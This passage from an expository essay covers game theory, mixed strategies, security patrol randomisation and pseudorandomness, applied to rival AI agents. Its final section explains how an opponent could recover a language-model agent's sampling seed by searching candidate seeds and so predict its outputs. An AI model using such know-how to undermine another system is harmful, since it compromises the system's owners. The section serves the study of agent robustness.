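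Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this holds generally. The players' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is consistent on the questions they ask, and some reflective oracle leads the players to each Nash equilibrium. Alice and Bob can each know the other's code and probabilities, but neither can learn in advance how the oracle will answer the other's question, because it draws each random answer separately.

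The paper compares this to an older idea of the philosophers James Joyce and Allan Gibbard, that a choice should still look best after you consider what you learn from making it. If Bob predicts Alice accurately and she decides on heads, her decision is evidence that he will show tails, so she would rather have chosen tails. She would have no such regret if she decided to toss a coin.

No real agent has a reflective oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, prove that some reflective oracle is "limit computable", which means that a program can make a series of guesses that get as close as you like to the oracle's answers, but you can't tell from the program when a guess is close enough. The two players must also use the same oracle. If a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one they play, so players with different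 oracles might expect different ones. Wyeth and colleagues find a shared oracle hard to justify in general, but suggest that it may be reasonable for partly cooperative systems, such as members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Rivals seem the least likely to share an oracle.

### The grain-of-truth problem

So far the players have had each other's programs. If Alice can see only Bob's past moves, she has to start with beliefs about what strategy he might be following, update them as she watches him, and choose the best reply to what she expects him to do. Economists call such a player Bayesian.

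Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game eventually come close to playing a Nash equilibrium. The result's main condition, which they called a grain of truth, is that each player's initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to the opponent's actual strategy.

The condition is hard to meet. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, give an example in which Alice and Bob each believe that the other is tossing a coin of unknown but fixed bias. Alice's estimate of Bob's bias will almost never make heads and tails exactly equal in value to her, so she shows one side with certainty and switches when her estimate moves far enough. Bob does the same. Neither is tossing a coin of fixed bias, so each player's initial beliefs ruled out what the other actually does. Alice could widen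 her beliefs to include players who reason as Bob does, but her best reply would then become more complicated, and Bob's beliefs might not include it.

The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies of players who believe their opponents come from that class. Before 2016, researchers had solved it only for small examples. In one example, each player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperates up to a chosen round, or until the other defects, and then defects forever. If the class also includes the strategy of copying the opponent's last move, it no longer contains all the best replies.

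Leike and colleagues use the class of all strategies that a coin-tossing program can carry out with a reflective oracle. The class contains every computable strategy and also best replies to beliefs about the class, because a program can find one by querying the oracle about which action is worth more.

Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. If all the players know the game and hold suitable beliefs over the class, their play eventually comes close to an approximate equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up showing heads about half the time. This is surprising because a player never needs to randomise to maximise expected payoff; some deterministic strategy always does at least as well. But that strategy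 may lie outside the class, and the oracle can break ties at random.

Players who don't know what game they are in may never get this far. In an example from Leike and colleagues, Alice repeats heads, heads, tails forever and Bob always shows heads, so she wins two rounds in three. Each strongly believes that departing from the pattern would mean never being rewarded again. Bob could win every round by showing the opposite of Alice's next move, but he never finds out because his beliefs make trying it look too dangerous.

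The paper's remedy is Thompson sampling. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws another. This makes the agent try things it would otherwise avoid. In any computable game, if every player uses Thompson sampling, the probability that each is playing within any chosen margin of the best reply approaches 1. The theorem gives no limit on how many rounds this takes, so it guarantees nothing for two AI agents that meet for a few hundred rounds.

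### Foster and Young's impossibility theorem

Foster and Young reach the opposite conclusion about a slightly different game, played for treats instead of pennies. If both players show heads, Bob buys Alice an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, he buys her a milkshake. If the sides differ, Alice buys Bob a Coke or a bag of chips. Each player knows only his or her own tastes.

Suppose the record of play leads Bob to expect heads from Alice with probability 0.127. A strictly rational Bob will toss a coin only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to him at that probability. His tastes could take any value in a continuous range, so the chance of an exact tie is zero. He therefore shows one side for certain, and by the same reasoning so does Alice. If both also predicted well, the contradiction of mutual perfect prediction would recur, so at least one of them must be predicting badly.

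James Jordan had already used this argument in 1993 for players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extend it to players who plan ahead, under these conditions:

1. Two players repeat a zero-sum game with finitely many actions, and every equilibrium of the game gives every action some probability.
2. Before play begins, chance adds a small amount to each payoff, drawn independently from a continuous distribution. Each player sees only his or her own payoffs.
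3. Both players are perfectly rational. They take the better option however small the difference, and they value later rewards less than earlier ones.
4. They base their predictions of each other only on the moves they have seen.

If the added amounts are small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles close to equilibrium. A player learns to predict if the average squared gap between its forecast probabilities and the true ones shrinks to zero. The theorem holds for any initial beliefs and any learning method.

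The harder proof for patient players also depends on ties. If both players forecast well for a long stretch, neither can expect to win more than a tiny amount, because the game is almost zero-sum and each could always toss a fair coin. Both must then randomise in every round of the stretch, because otherwise the opponent would foresee the move and win. But a player randomises only when exactly indifferent between moves, which happens with probability zero.

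According to the published abstract of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, the forecasts are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time", though not necessarily always. An onlooker may see more order than the players do. In matching pennies, if each player replies to the opponent's average past play, the long-run frequencies approach fifty-fifty, even though each move is deterministic.

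Wyeth and colleagues' result doesn't contradict this theorem, because it applies in a different mathematical setting. Their class of strategies is countable (its members could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), and it can't accommodate payoffs disturbed by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also determines what probabilities to fill in for programs that never finish. Wyeth and colleagues explain that this gives it enough influence over a player's beliefs to make two actions exactly equal in value. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the same explanation.

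John Nachbar's earlier impossibility results also do not rule out the oracle. One of his conditions is, roughly, that for every random strategy in the class there is a deterministic one that takes only actions the random one might take. The oracle's class breaks this condition because it contains a strategy that, in round *t*, uses the oracle to find what the *t*-th program on a list of all programs would do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on that list, so each one eventually takes an action that this strategy would never take.

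For AI agents, the third of Foster and Young's conditions matters most. A computer stores payoffs to a limited number of digits, so exact ties can happen. More importantly, an agent can ignore tiny gains. If the disturbances in matching pennies are at most a hundredth of a penny, a player who tosses a fair coin every round expects to lose at most a hundredth of a penny a round. Two agents that accept this small loss can forecast each other's odds almost perfectly. An agent that always takes the action with the slightly higher estimated value is worse off, because any rival that can reproduce its estimates can predict its every move. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that read each other's code, since its players learn only from moves.

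### Wolpert's inference devices

In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), the physicist David Wolpert treats anything that observes, predicts or remembers as an "inference device", without reference to payoffs or rationality. Such a device has a setup, which fixes the question it answers, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. It can infer a quantity if, for every yes-or-no question about that quantity, some setup guarantees the right answer.

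*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, a later paper by Wolpert, states that no two "distinguishable" devices can infer each other's conclusions. Two devices are distinguishable if any setup of one can occur with any setup of the other, so neither even partly controls the other.

We can see why if Alice's device must answer "Will Bob's device conclude yes?" and Bob's must answer "Will Alice's device conclude no?" If both were right, Alice's device would conclude yes exactly when Bob's does, and Bob's would conclude yes exactly when Alice's concludes no. Both conditions can't hold, so the devices can't both be right. As in matching pennies, one device succeeds only if the two conclusions match, and the other only if they differ.

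The result doesn't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of light, so it applies to AI agents as much as to anything else. But it rules out only a guarantee that both agents will answer correctly. Alice may still infer Bob's conclusions while he can't infer hers. Both may be right 99 times in 100, or know each other's odds exactly.

### Agents with limited computation

Most theories of rational choice assume that an agent knows everything that follows logically from what it knows, which no AI system does. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) drops this assumption. Its agents face a series of decisions, such as bets on the digits of π or games against other agents. Each decision has a definite best answer that the agent may lack time to compute.

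Roughly, an agent is rational in this sense if it tests, infinitely often, each efficiently computable hypothesis about which actions bring rewards, and follows those whose predicted rewards it actually receives. Such agents learn to value a random lottery at its average payoff, and to do the same for a pseudo-random lottery, whose outcome is fixed but too hard for them to compute. So if Alice can't compute Bob's next move from his program, a sufficiently irregular sequence of moves may work as well against her as real coin tosses.

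When these agents play each other, theory doesn't predict a single outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a "folk theorem", game theorists' name for a result that describes the range of outcomes repeated play can sustain.

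## What a hidden random choice is worth

Two rivals that model each other can learn the exact probability of each action the other might take without knowing which action it will randomly select. In a zero-sum game, we can calculate how much it is worth to keep that selection hidden.

### The difference between two guarantees

The worth of unpredictability to Bob is the best average payoff he can guarantee with mixed strategies (his security value) minus the best he can guarantee with pure ones:

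$$W \;=\; \max_{x}\,\min_{j}\,\sum_i x_i A_{ij} \;-\; \max_{i}\,\min_{j}\,A_{ij}$$

Here *A<sub>ij</sub>* is Bob's payoff when he takes action *i* and Alice takes action *j*, and *x<sub>i</sub>* is the probability he gives to action *i*. In both terms Alice picks the reply that is worst for Bob, knowing only his probabilities in the first term and his action in the second. *W* can't be negative, because a pure strategy is a mixed strategy that gives one action all the probability.

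*Game Theory (Part 15)* finds the mixed security value by drawing a graph. In matching pennies, suppose Bob shows heads with probability *p*. He expects 1 − 2*p* pennies if Alice shows heads and 2*p* − 1 if she shows tails. For each *p*, his worst case is the lower of these two lines. It is highest at *p* = ½, where the lines cross and he expects 0. If he can't randomise, *p* must be 0 or 1, and his worst case is −1. His hidden coin toss is therefore worth 0 − (−1) = 1 penny a round.

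The table gives the same calculation for the other games described so far. It counts a win as 1 and a loss as −1 in tic-tac-toe and rock-paper-scissors, and a hit as 1 for the bomber and −1 for the submarine.

| Game | Player | Guarantee without randomness | Guarantee with randomness | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | Either | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Either | −1 | 0 | 1 |
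| Coins in one hand | Chooser | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Coins in one hand | Hider | −1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |
| Submarine and bomber | Submarine | −1 | −1/4 | 3/4 |
| Submarine and bomber | Bomber | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unpredictability can be worth more to one player than to the other. In the coin-hiding game without randomness, Chooser can't guarantee winning anything and Hider can't guarantee losing less than one coin, so their guarantees are one coin apart. With randomness, Chooser can guarantee an average win of 2/3 of a coin, and Hider can limit the average loss to the same amount. Chooser's guarantee therefore improves by 2/3 of a coin and Hider's by 1/3. The two improvements always add up to the gap between the players' guarantees without randomness.

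A hidden random choice is worth nothing in tic-tac-toe or any other zero-sum game with an equilibrium in pure strategies. In other games, it can be valuable to one player and worthless to the other. Suppose Bob, but not Alice, may sit out a round of matching pennies for free. He can guarantee himself 0 by openly sitting out every round, and a hidden coin toss would guarantee him no more than that. Alice still needs a hidden coin toss, because Bob can play and win whenever he foresees her choice. If sitting out costs Bob a fifth of a penny, a hidden coin toss is worth a fifth of a penny to him.

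A hidden random choice can be worth more when there are more options. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, Bob keeps his profits in a password-protected account, and Alice would steal them if she could predict the password. Suppose Bob picks among *n* passwords with equal probability and Alice gets one guess. If the account holds *L*, the hidden choice is worth *L*(1 − 1/*n*), which is half the money with two possible passwords and 99.99 per cent of it with a four-digit code.

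All these figures assume a rival who would otherwise foresee Bob's action and make the best reply. Against an opponent who isn't trying to predict him, he may lose nothing by showing heads every time.

### Knowing the odds and knowing the draw

Kovařík and colleagues distinguish two kinds of prediction, which they call simulation. In their setting, Bob sends a robot to play for him, and Alice can pay a cost *c* to analyse it first. Mixed-strategy simulation tells her the robot's probabilities. Pure-strategy simulation tells her the very action the robot will take, random draws included. If *σ* is the robot's mixed strategy, *s* is the action it draws, and *u*(*a*, *s*) is Alice's payoff from replying with *a*, then her expected payoffs are

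$$\text{mixed-strategy simulation:}\quad \max_a\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\sigma}\,[u(a,s)] \;-\; c$$

$$\text{pure-strategy simulation:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\sigma}\,[\max_a\, u(a,s)] \;-\; c$$

With mixed-strategy simulation she has to choose one reply that does well on average over the robot's possible draws, but with pure-strategy simulation she can choose a different reply for each draw.

The biased player described earlier throws rock 40 per cent of the time, and paper and scissors 30 per cent each. A modeller who knows only these odds throws paper and earns an average of 0.1 a round, while one who foresees the draw earns 1. The biased player therefore loses 0.1 a round through his imperfect odds, and hiding the draw saves him the other 0.9. Over a hundred rounds, a modeller who foresees the draw wins every round, while one who knows only the odds expects to finish ten wins ahead, though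 luck will typically move that result by about eight either way.

If Bob plays his best strategy against each kind of simulation, the difference between Alice's two payoffs, ignoring the cost, is exactly *W*. This is because randomising doesn't help Bob against pure-strategy simulation. Alice responds to each draw separately, so his average payoff can't be higher than what his best single action guarantees. Kovařík and colleagues note that an owner who is certain of facing pure-strategy simulation might as well send a robot that doesn't randomise.

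The timing of Bob's draw also matters. Instead of sending a robot that randomises, he could build three robots, each limited to a different throw, and send one at random. His overall odds are the same, but Alice now examines a robot whose throw is already fixed, so even mixed-strategy simulation reveals it. The table shows what she earns per round, before paying for the simulation.

| What Bob sends | Alice knows only Bob's overall odds | Mixed-strategy simulation | Pure-strategy simulation |
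|---|---|---|---|
| One robot that draws each throw with probability 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One of three fixed robots, each with probability 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One robot that draws rock 40%, paper 30%, scissors 30% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| One of three fixed robots, with the same 40–30–30 odds | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

A company that picks one of several trading programs at random and then releases it has made the second robot-owner's mistake if its rivals can test the release. To stay unpredictable, the program has to make its own draw during the contest. (Simulation has different effects when the two sides could gain by trusting each other.)

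### Protection rather than superiority

In *Matching Pennies and Strategy*, the psychologist Joachim Krueger describes the equilibrium mix in matching pennies as protecting a rational player from exploitation. It doesn't make the player better at winning. Against someone who always throws rock, a player who throws rock, paper and scissors equally often wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and draws the rest, while a player who always throws paper wins every round.

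All three throws do equally well against an equal mix, so no throw the opponent chooses lowers their expected score. To earn more, Bob has to leave the equilibrium by throwing paper more often, which makes him exploitable in turn.

In some other games, an equilibrium mix benefits from an opponent's errors. The submarine that chooses with equal probability among the eight positions around the edge of its grid is hit one time in four if the bomber aims at any outer square, and never if the bomber aims at the centre. Unlike players in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, the bomber has an action that is strictly worse than the others against the equilibrium mix, so the mix can earn more than the value of the game.

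Even with the best mix, a player may lose on average. Theorem of the Day's *Von Neumann's Minimax Theorem* gives an example in which Alice and Bob each choose red or blue. In one version, Bob pays Alice 4 if the colours match. If they differ, she pays him 2 if she chose red and 6 if she chose blue. The game favours Alice, even though her possible wins and losses both total 8. If Bob tosses a fair coin, she can choose red every time and win an average of 1 a round. His best strategy is to choose red with probability 3/8, which reduces his average loss to 1/4 a round. He can't reduce it further, because Alice can guarantee herself that average by choosing red with probability 5/8.

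In matching pennies, a weak agent can expect to break even however intelligent its opponent is, as long as it chooses by tossing a fair coin and keeps the result hidden. This works because the rules are fair and the outcome of the game depends entirely on a hidden choice. In the red-and-blue game, the same precautions only limit the weak agent's losses.

Scriven's Cold War example shows that a hidden random choice can lose its value when the stronger side has better options. The defender has a 75 per cent chance of stopping an attack if all its missiles are at the right city. The attacker therefore succeeds 25 per cent of the time if the defender foresees its choice, but 62.5 per cent of the time if it chooses randomly between two cities and hides the choice. If the defender buys enough missiles to protect both cities equally well, the attacker's chance falls back to 25 per cent, whether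 or not the choice is secret.

A weak player has even less to hide in chess. The opponent sees each move before replying, and some fixed plan is provably as good as any random one. A player who can't find that plan may still benefit from varying the opening, so that the opponent can't prepare for it. But choosing at random among all legal moves would only make the player weaker.

### Patrols that attackers can watch

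Police at Los Angeles International Airport have too few officers to protect every road and terminal at once. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that they used to set up one road checkpoint a day in a fixed, repeating sequence. An attacker who took notes could work out which road would have the checkpoint on any given day. In August 2007 the police started using ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes), a program that produces random schedules for the checkpoints. Since November 2007 it has also produced them for dog patrols in the airport's eight terminals.

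Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, model the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it before replying. The police lead and the attacker follows. The program produces a schedule in three steps:

1. It builds a table of payoffs for each type of attacker, such as a smuggler or a well-financed terrorist. The payoffs depend on the chance of catching the attacker at each place and on the damage an attack there would do.
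2. It calculates the mix of patrols with the best expected result for the police, on the assumption that each type of attacker knows the mix and chooses the best target against it. For the dogs, the mix covers up to 784 possible arrangements.
3. It draws a schedule at random from that mix.

If there are two checkpoints for three roads, one of them unimportant, the program might cover the two important roads 70 per cent of the time and each of the other two pairs 15 per cent of the time. Officers can override the schedule, but frequent changes would distort these probabilities, so the program warns them when they forbid a likely arrangement or force an unlikely one.

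An attacker who watches the airport for months can learn these odds, which amounts to mixed-strategy simulation. To have the equivalent of pure-strategy simulation, the attacker would need tomorrow's schedule. Newspapers and television stations covered the system widely, and Taylor and colleagues say that knowing about it doesn't make it less effective.

In a zero-sum game, the police would lose nothing by letting attackers learn the odds, but they would gain nothing either. The airport game isn't zero-sum, because an attacker may benefit from publicity even if the police catch him. In games of this kind, the leader can actually gain by committing to known odds. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, give a small example, with the leader's payoff first:

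| | Follower plays *c* | Follower plays *d* |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays *a*** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader plays *b*** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both move at once, the leader plays *a*, which gives a higher payoff than *b* whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays *c*, so the leader gets 1. If the leader can commit openly to *b*, the follower replies with *d* and the leader gets 2. The leader does best by committing to play each action half the time. The follower then expects ½ from either reply, and if he chooses *d*, the leader gets an average of 2.5. A leader who doesn't want to rely on the follower choosing *d* when both replies are equally good can play *b* 51 per cent of the time, which makes *d* strictly better for him and still gives the leader an average of 2.49.

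The leader in this example needs the follower to know and believe the odds. If the follower thought she would go back to *a*, he would play *c* again. But she also has to keep each draw secret, because he would also play *c* if he foresaw *a*.

For a class of security games that includes the one at the airport, Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the best odds for the police to commit to are also equilibrium odds when the attacker cannot see them. The police can therefore use the same odds without knowing whether anyone is watching. If an attacker who watches finds several targets equally attractive, the police can adjust the odds slightly to steer him towards the one where an attack would hurt them least. The result may not hold if the attacker can strike several targets at once.

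Pita and colleagues compare ARMOR's schedules with ones that give every option equal probability. For one checkpoint and a particular mix of attackers, the expected payoff to the police is −1.72 with ARMOR and −2.112 with equal odds. For dog patrols on one Friday, the payoff is 1.37 with three teams scheduled by ARMOR and −1.47 with six teams placed with equal odds. These results come from the model and depend on the payoffs that experts put into it, but they show how much well-chosen odds can matter once the draw is hidden.

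Taylor and colleagues also describe laboratory tests in which people played attackers in a game about pirates and treasure. ARMOR's method did better than equal odds in every condition, whether the players could see the defender's strategy perfectly or not at all.

Evidence from the airport is weaker. In January 2009, officers found firearms in seven checkpoint stops, which Taylor and colleagues call encouraging but "not conclusive". A bigger budget had also let the police run several checkpoints at a time instead of one, and that alone might explain the additional finds. Nobody can count the attacks that the patrols deterred. The police thought well enough of ARMOR to keep using it for ten years, according to *AI for Social Impact* (2020). *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) lists related systems for assigning American air marshals to flights and planning Coast Guard patrols.

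A trial in the Indian state of Rajasthan provides better field evidence about random patrols, although it didn't use game-theoretic software. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston, 2019) describes a campaign against drunk driving in which local police chiefs named the three best places for checkpoints. The researchers assigned some police stations to use the best place every time and others to use one of the three at random each night. Comparison stations ran no campaign.

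At stations with random checkpoints, night-time accidents fell by 29 per cent and night-time deaths by 30 per cent relative to the comparison group. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on accidents or deaths. The difference between random and fixed checkpoints was statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths. After the first two weeks, officers at fixed checkpoints also caught slightly fewer drunk drivers per night than those at random ones, even though the fixed checkpoints were in the most promising places, which suggests that drivers had learned to avoid them. J-PAL's summary of the trial, *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, reports that daytime accidents rose by nearly 10 per cent in the areas with random checkpoints, probably because people who wouldn't give up drunk driving started drinking earlier.

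The trial can't fully separate the effect of surprise from the effect of covering more roads, because the random schedule put officers on three roads instead of one and no station visited the three in a predictable order. Duflo and colleagues find that the best odds of choosing each road depend on what drivers already believe. Using a model fitted to the trial, they estimate that the police should have put 35 per cent of their checkpoints on the most popular road, which is close to an equal split among the three. If such campaigns were regular and drivers knew what to expect, the best plan would be a 21-day campaign with 75 per cent of the checkpoints on that road.

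## How much randomness and computation unpredictability takes

A program that plays thousands of rounds may compute all its choices from one short seed instead of drawing fresh randomness each round. Suppose Bob uses such a program to play matching pennies against Alice, who knows the program but not the seed. If she has unlimited computing power, she can win almost every round of a long match, however random his moves look.

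### The halving argument

If Bob's seed is *k* bits long, it has 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible values. Alice starts with all of them on a list. In each round she does the following:

1. She runs Bob's program with every seed still on the list and counts how many of them lead to heads and how many to tails.
2. She shows the side that has the majority.
3. When Bob has shown his coin, she crosses off every seed that would have led to the other side.

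Whenever Alice is wrong, the majority was wrong, so she crosses off at least half of the remaining seeds. She never crosses off the true one. After *m* errors the list therefore holds at most 2<sup>*k*−*m*</sup> seeds and at least one, which means that

$$1 \le 2^{\,k-m}, \quad\text{so}\quad m \le k$$

With a 128-bit seed and 10,000 rounds, Alice makes at most 128 errors, so she wins at least 9,872 rounds and finishes at least 9,744 pennies ahead, however complicated Bob's program is. In rock-paper-scissors, the most common prediction may come from only a third of the seeds left on the list, so an error may remove only a third of them, but she still makes at most 218 errors.

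Learning theorists call this the halving algorithm, and lecture notes from George Mason University cite a 1972 paper by Barzdin and Freivald for it. The notes also include the question of what happens if no candidate fits the record. That can happen here if Alice has a detail of the program wrong or Bob sometimes tosses a real coin, because she may then cross off the true seed.

Budinich and Fortnow prove a stronger result about averages. If Bob picks his *k*-bit seed at random and the match lasts *n* rounds, Alice's expected payoff is at least 1 − *k*/*n* pennies a round. For 128 bits and 10,000 rounds that is 0.987, so she makes at most 64 errors on average.

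The proof adds up what she wins and what she learns. Let *p* be the share of the remaining seeds that agree with the majority. She expects to win 2*p* − 1 pennies in the round, and Bob's move tells her *H*(*p*) bits about the seed, where *H*(*p*) is the average surprise of an event with probability *p*. For every *p* from ½ to 1,

$$(2p-1) + H(p) \;\ge\; 1$$

Her expected winnings in a round range from nothing, when the seeds split evenly and she learns one bit, to a penny, when they all agree and she learns nothing. Her expected winnings in pennies and the bits she learns therefore add up to at least *n* over the match. The seed contains only *k* bits, so she can expect to win at least *n* − *k* pennies.

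### How many coins a match takes

Budinich and Fortnow use this result to work out when an approximate equilibrium exists, meaning a pair of strategies in which neither player could gain more than *γ* a round on average by switching. If both players have unlimited computing power, *n* rounds of matching pennies have such an equilibrium if and only if each player has (1 − *γ*)*n* random coins. If *γ* is a tenth of a penny, each player needs 9,000 random coins for 10,000 rounds.

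Nine thousand coins each are enough. If both players toss them in the first 9,000 rounds, then Alice always shows heads and Bob alternates in the last 1,000, they still break even. Either could switch and win all of the last 1,000 rounds, but that would add only a tenth of a penny a round over the whole match. If both had fewer coins, each could earn more than a tenth of a penny a round by using the majority vote. They can't both be earning that much already in a zero-sum game, so at least one would want to switch. The exact equilibrium, in which each player has *n* coins, disappears if either is a single coin short.

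These figures assume fair coins. Neyman and Okada (2000), in *Repeated Games with Bounded Entropy*, measure randomness by entropy, the average surprise of a draw, which also applies to biased coins. Suppose Bob has half a bit of entropy a round. If he tosses a coin that lands heads 89 per cent of the time, which has almost exactly that entropy, Alice can win 0.78 pennies a round from him. If he instead tosses a fair coin every other round and accepts that he will lose the rest, he loses an average of 0.5 pennies a round. Neyman and Okada's theorem on long repeated games implies that he can't guarantee a smaller average loss.

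A player who cares less about later rounds needs fewer coin flips. Budinich and Fortnow show that a finite number is enough even if the game never ends. If each round matters 1 per cent less than the one before, 917 flips keep the opponent's total possible gain below a hundredth of a penny.

### Seeds that a limited modeller cannot exploit

Alice can't carry out the majority vote against a 128-bit seed in practice. There are about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible seeds, and a machine that tested a billion billion of them a second would take about ten trillion years to test them all. Budinich and Fortnow point out that the vote involves a counting problem with no known fast general method. But a particular program may have a weakness that lets her skip the search, so Bob needs a program without one.

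Cryptographers build such programs from one-way functions, calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a likely example. A computer does it almost instantly, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product.

A pseudorandom generator expands a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that this is equivalent to the condition Bob cares about directly, that no efficient program can predict the next bit from the earlier ones noticeably better than by guessing. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby proved in 1999 that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do.

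Budinich and Fortnow apply this to players who run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Suppose each player has only *n*<sup>*δ*</sup> coins, where *δ* may be any positive number. With *δ* = ½, each player would have a thousand coins for a million rounds. Approximate equilibria exist for every such *δ* if and only if one-way functions exist. In these equilibria, the gain from switching shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*n* as *n* grows.

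The theorem implies that Alice has no efficient strategy that beats Bob's generator noticeably often. If she had one, anyone could use it to test whether a string came from the generator, by playing it against the string and checking whether it won a certain round. It would win that round half the time against real coin tosses and more often against the generator. By definition, no efficient test can distinguish a pseudorandom generator's output from real coin tosses in this way. Conversely, if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient program can predict each player's moves better than chance, and at least one player would gain by using it.

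No one has proved that one-way functions exist, and *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) calls the question of their existence the major open problem of cryptography. The theorem also describes what happens as *n* grows without limit, so it doesn't tell Bob how long his seed should be for 10,000 rounds. For that he has to rely on generators that experts have tried and failed to break.

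Bob can use an even shorter seed if he has more computing time than Alice. In Budinich and Fortnow's theorem, Bob has only a fixed multiple of log *n* coins for a game of *n* rounds. For a million rounds, log<sub>2</sub> *n* is about 20, so he might have 100 coins. A polynomial-time player with enough time could try every seed of that length, but the theorem limits Alice to *n*<sup>*k*</sup> steps for some fixed *k*, allows Bob more time than her, and makes his seed long enough to be safe from her. Alice has more coins than Bob and protects herself with an ordinary pseudorandom generator. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist and that some problems solvable in exponential time need circuits of exponential size. The outcome depends on how much each side can compute relative to the other, as in Lewis and Richardson's objection to the Compatibility Premise.

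### Games in which one coin is enough

Hubáček and colleagues extend the need for randomness to other zero-sum games. If every equilibrium of a game played once requires a player to use at least *β* random bits, then every equilibrium of the game repeated *n* times requires that player to use at least *βn*. This result assumes that neither player has a limit on computation.

Hubáček and colleagues also show that if one-way functions did not exist, an efficient player could profit from any opponent whose supply of random bits grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This holds in repeated zero-sum games where neither player has an action that is always at least as good as the others. The player watches the opponent's moves until a learning algorithm can predict the next one, then makes the best reply. The proof guarantees a gain in only one round, so the guaranteed average gain per round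 shrinks as the match gets longer. Hubáček and colleagues leave open whether an efficient player could always gain a fixed amount per round.

The need for randomness can almost disappear when the players can both gain from cooperating. In one example, Alice and Bob can show heads or tails as before, but they can also cooperate or punish. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If one cooperates and the other shows a coin, the cooperator loses 3 and the other gets 6. If one punishes, the other gets at most −3. In a single round, there is an equilibrium in which both toss a fair coin and expect 0.

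In a match of *n* rounds, the players can cooperate until the last round and then each toss a coin to choose their final move. A player who breaks this pattern immediately gains 3, but the opponent then punishes until the end, which reduces the player's payoff by at least 3. One coin toss each is therefore enough for a match of any length. Each player can predict all of the other's moves except the last, and this predictability doesn't hurt either of them.

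Hubáček and colleagues prove that a fixed amount of randomness is enough in any repeated game where each player has some equilibrium that gives them more than the lowest payoff the others can force on them. No two-player zero-sum game meets this condition, because every equilibrium gives each player exactly that lowest payoff.

### What a more intelligent modeller can gain

Suppose Bob chooses his moves in a zero-sum game with the right odds, using a good random number generator. A more intelligent Alice can do better against him only by breaking the generator, obtaining its seed or influencing the source of his randomness.

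**Obtaining the seed.** In an AI agent built on a language model, the model's weights (numbers learned in training) and the prompt determine a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The software then picks one using a random number generator started from a sampling seed. If Alice has the weights, the prompt and the seed, and can reproduce the agent's software and hardware closely enough, she can compute its answer before the agent gives it. If she has everything except the seed, she can calculate only how likely each answer is.

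But Alice can find a short seed quickly. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values. She can compute the odds at every step from the text the agent has already produced, so she doesn't have to run the language model once for each seed. She only has to check which seeds would have made the generator pick that text. At a million seeds a second, this takes about 72 minutes. Each choice between two equally likely words rules out about half of the remaining seeds, so a few dozen such choices should be enough to identify the right one.

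Bob's unpredictability depends on how many seeds Alice has to consider, which can be far fewer than the seed's length suggests. If his program computes a 128-bit seed from the time in milliseconds, and Alice knows the method and the hour in which the program started, she has only 3.6 million candidates. With unlimited computation, she would make at most 21 errors, and even an ordinary computer could search all the candidates.

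Alice may also learn part of Bob's randomness as he uses it. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (Valizadeh and Gohari, 2017) studies a long zero-sum game in which one player draws on a random source and the opponent receives some information about each draw. The best average payoff the player can guarantee depends only on the entropy that remains once the opponent has that information, and is the same whether or not the player knows what has leaked.

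Suppose Bob's source produces two fair bits each round and Alice sees one of them, but he doesn't know which. If he used the first bit as his move, she would know his move half the time. He can break even by showing heads when the bits are equal and tails when they differ, because seeing only one bit doesn't help her predict his move.

Bob can also replace his seed from time to time. If he does so every 1,000 rounds, using fresh coin tosses, an Alice who steals one seed can foresee at most 1,000 moves with it. This doesn't protect him against an Alice with unlimited computing power, who starts a new list each time he changes the seed. Against her, he needs a fresh coin toss every round.

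Programmers often use random number generators designed for simulations, whose output has to be well spread but doesn't have to be hard to predict. An opponent may be able to work out such a generator's internal state from its output, without trying every seed. A generator designed for cryptography is much harder to attack, but it is safe only if the opponent has no fast way to reverse the function behind it. An opponent with a large quantum computer could factor products of primes quickly, and so break a generator that relies on factoring being hard. A much more intelligent opponent might also find a method that people have missed, and no proof rules this out.

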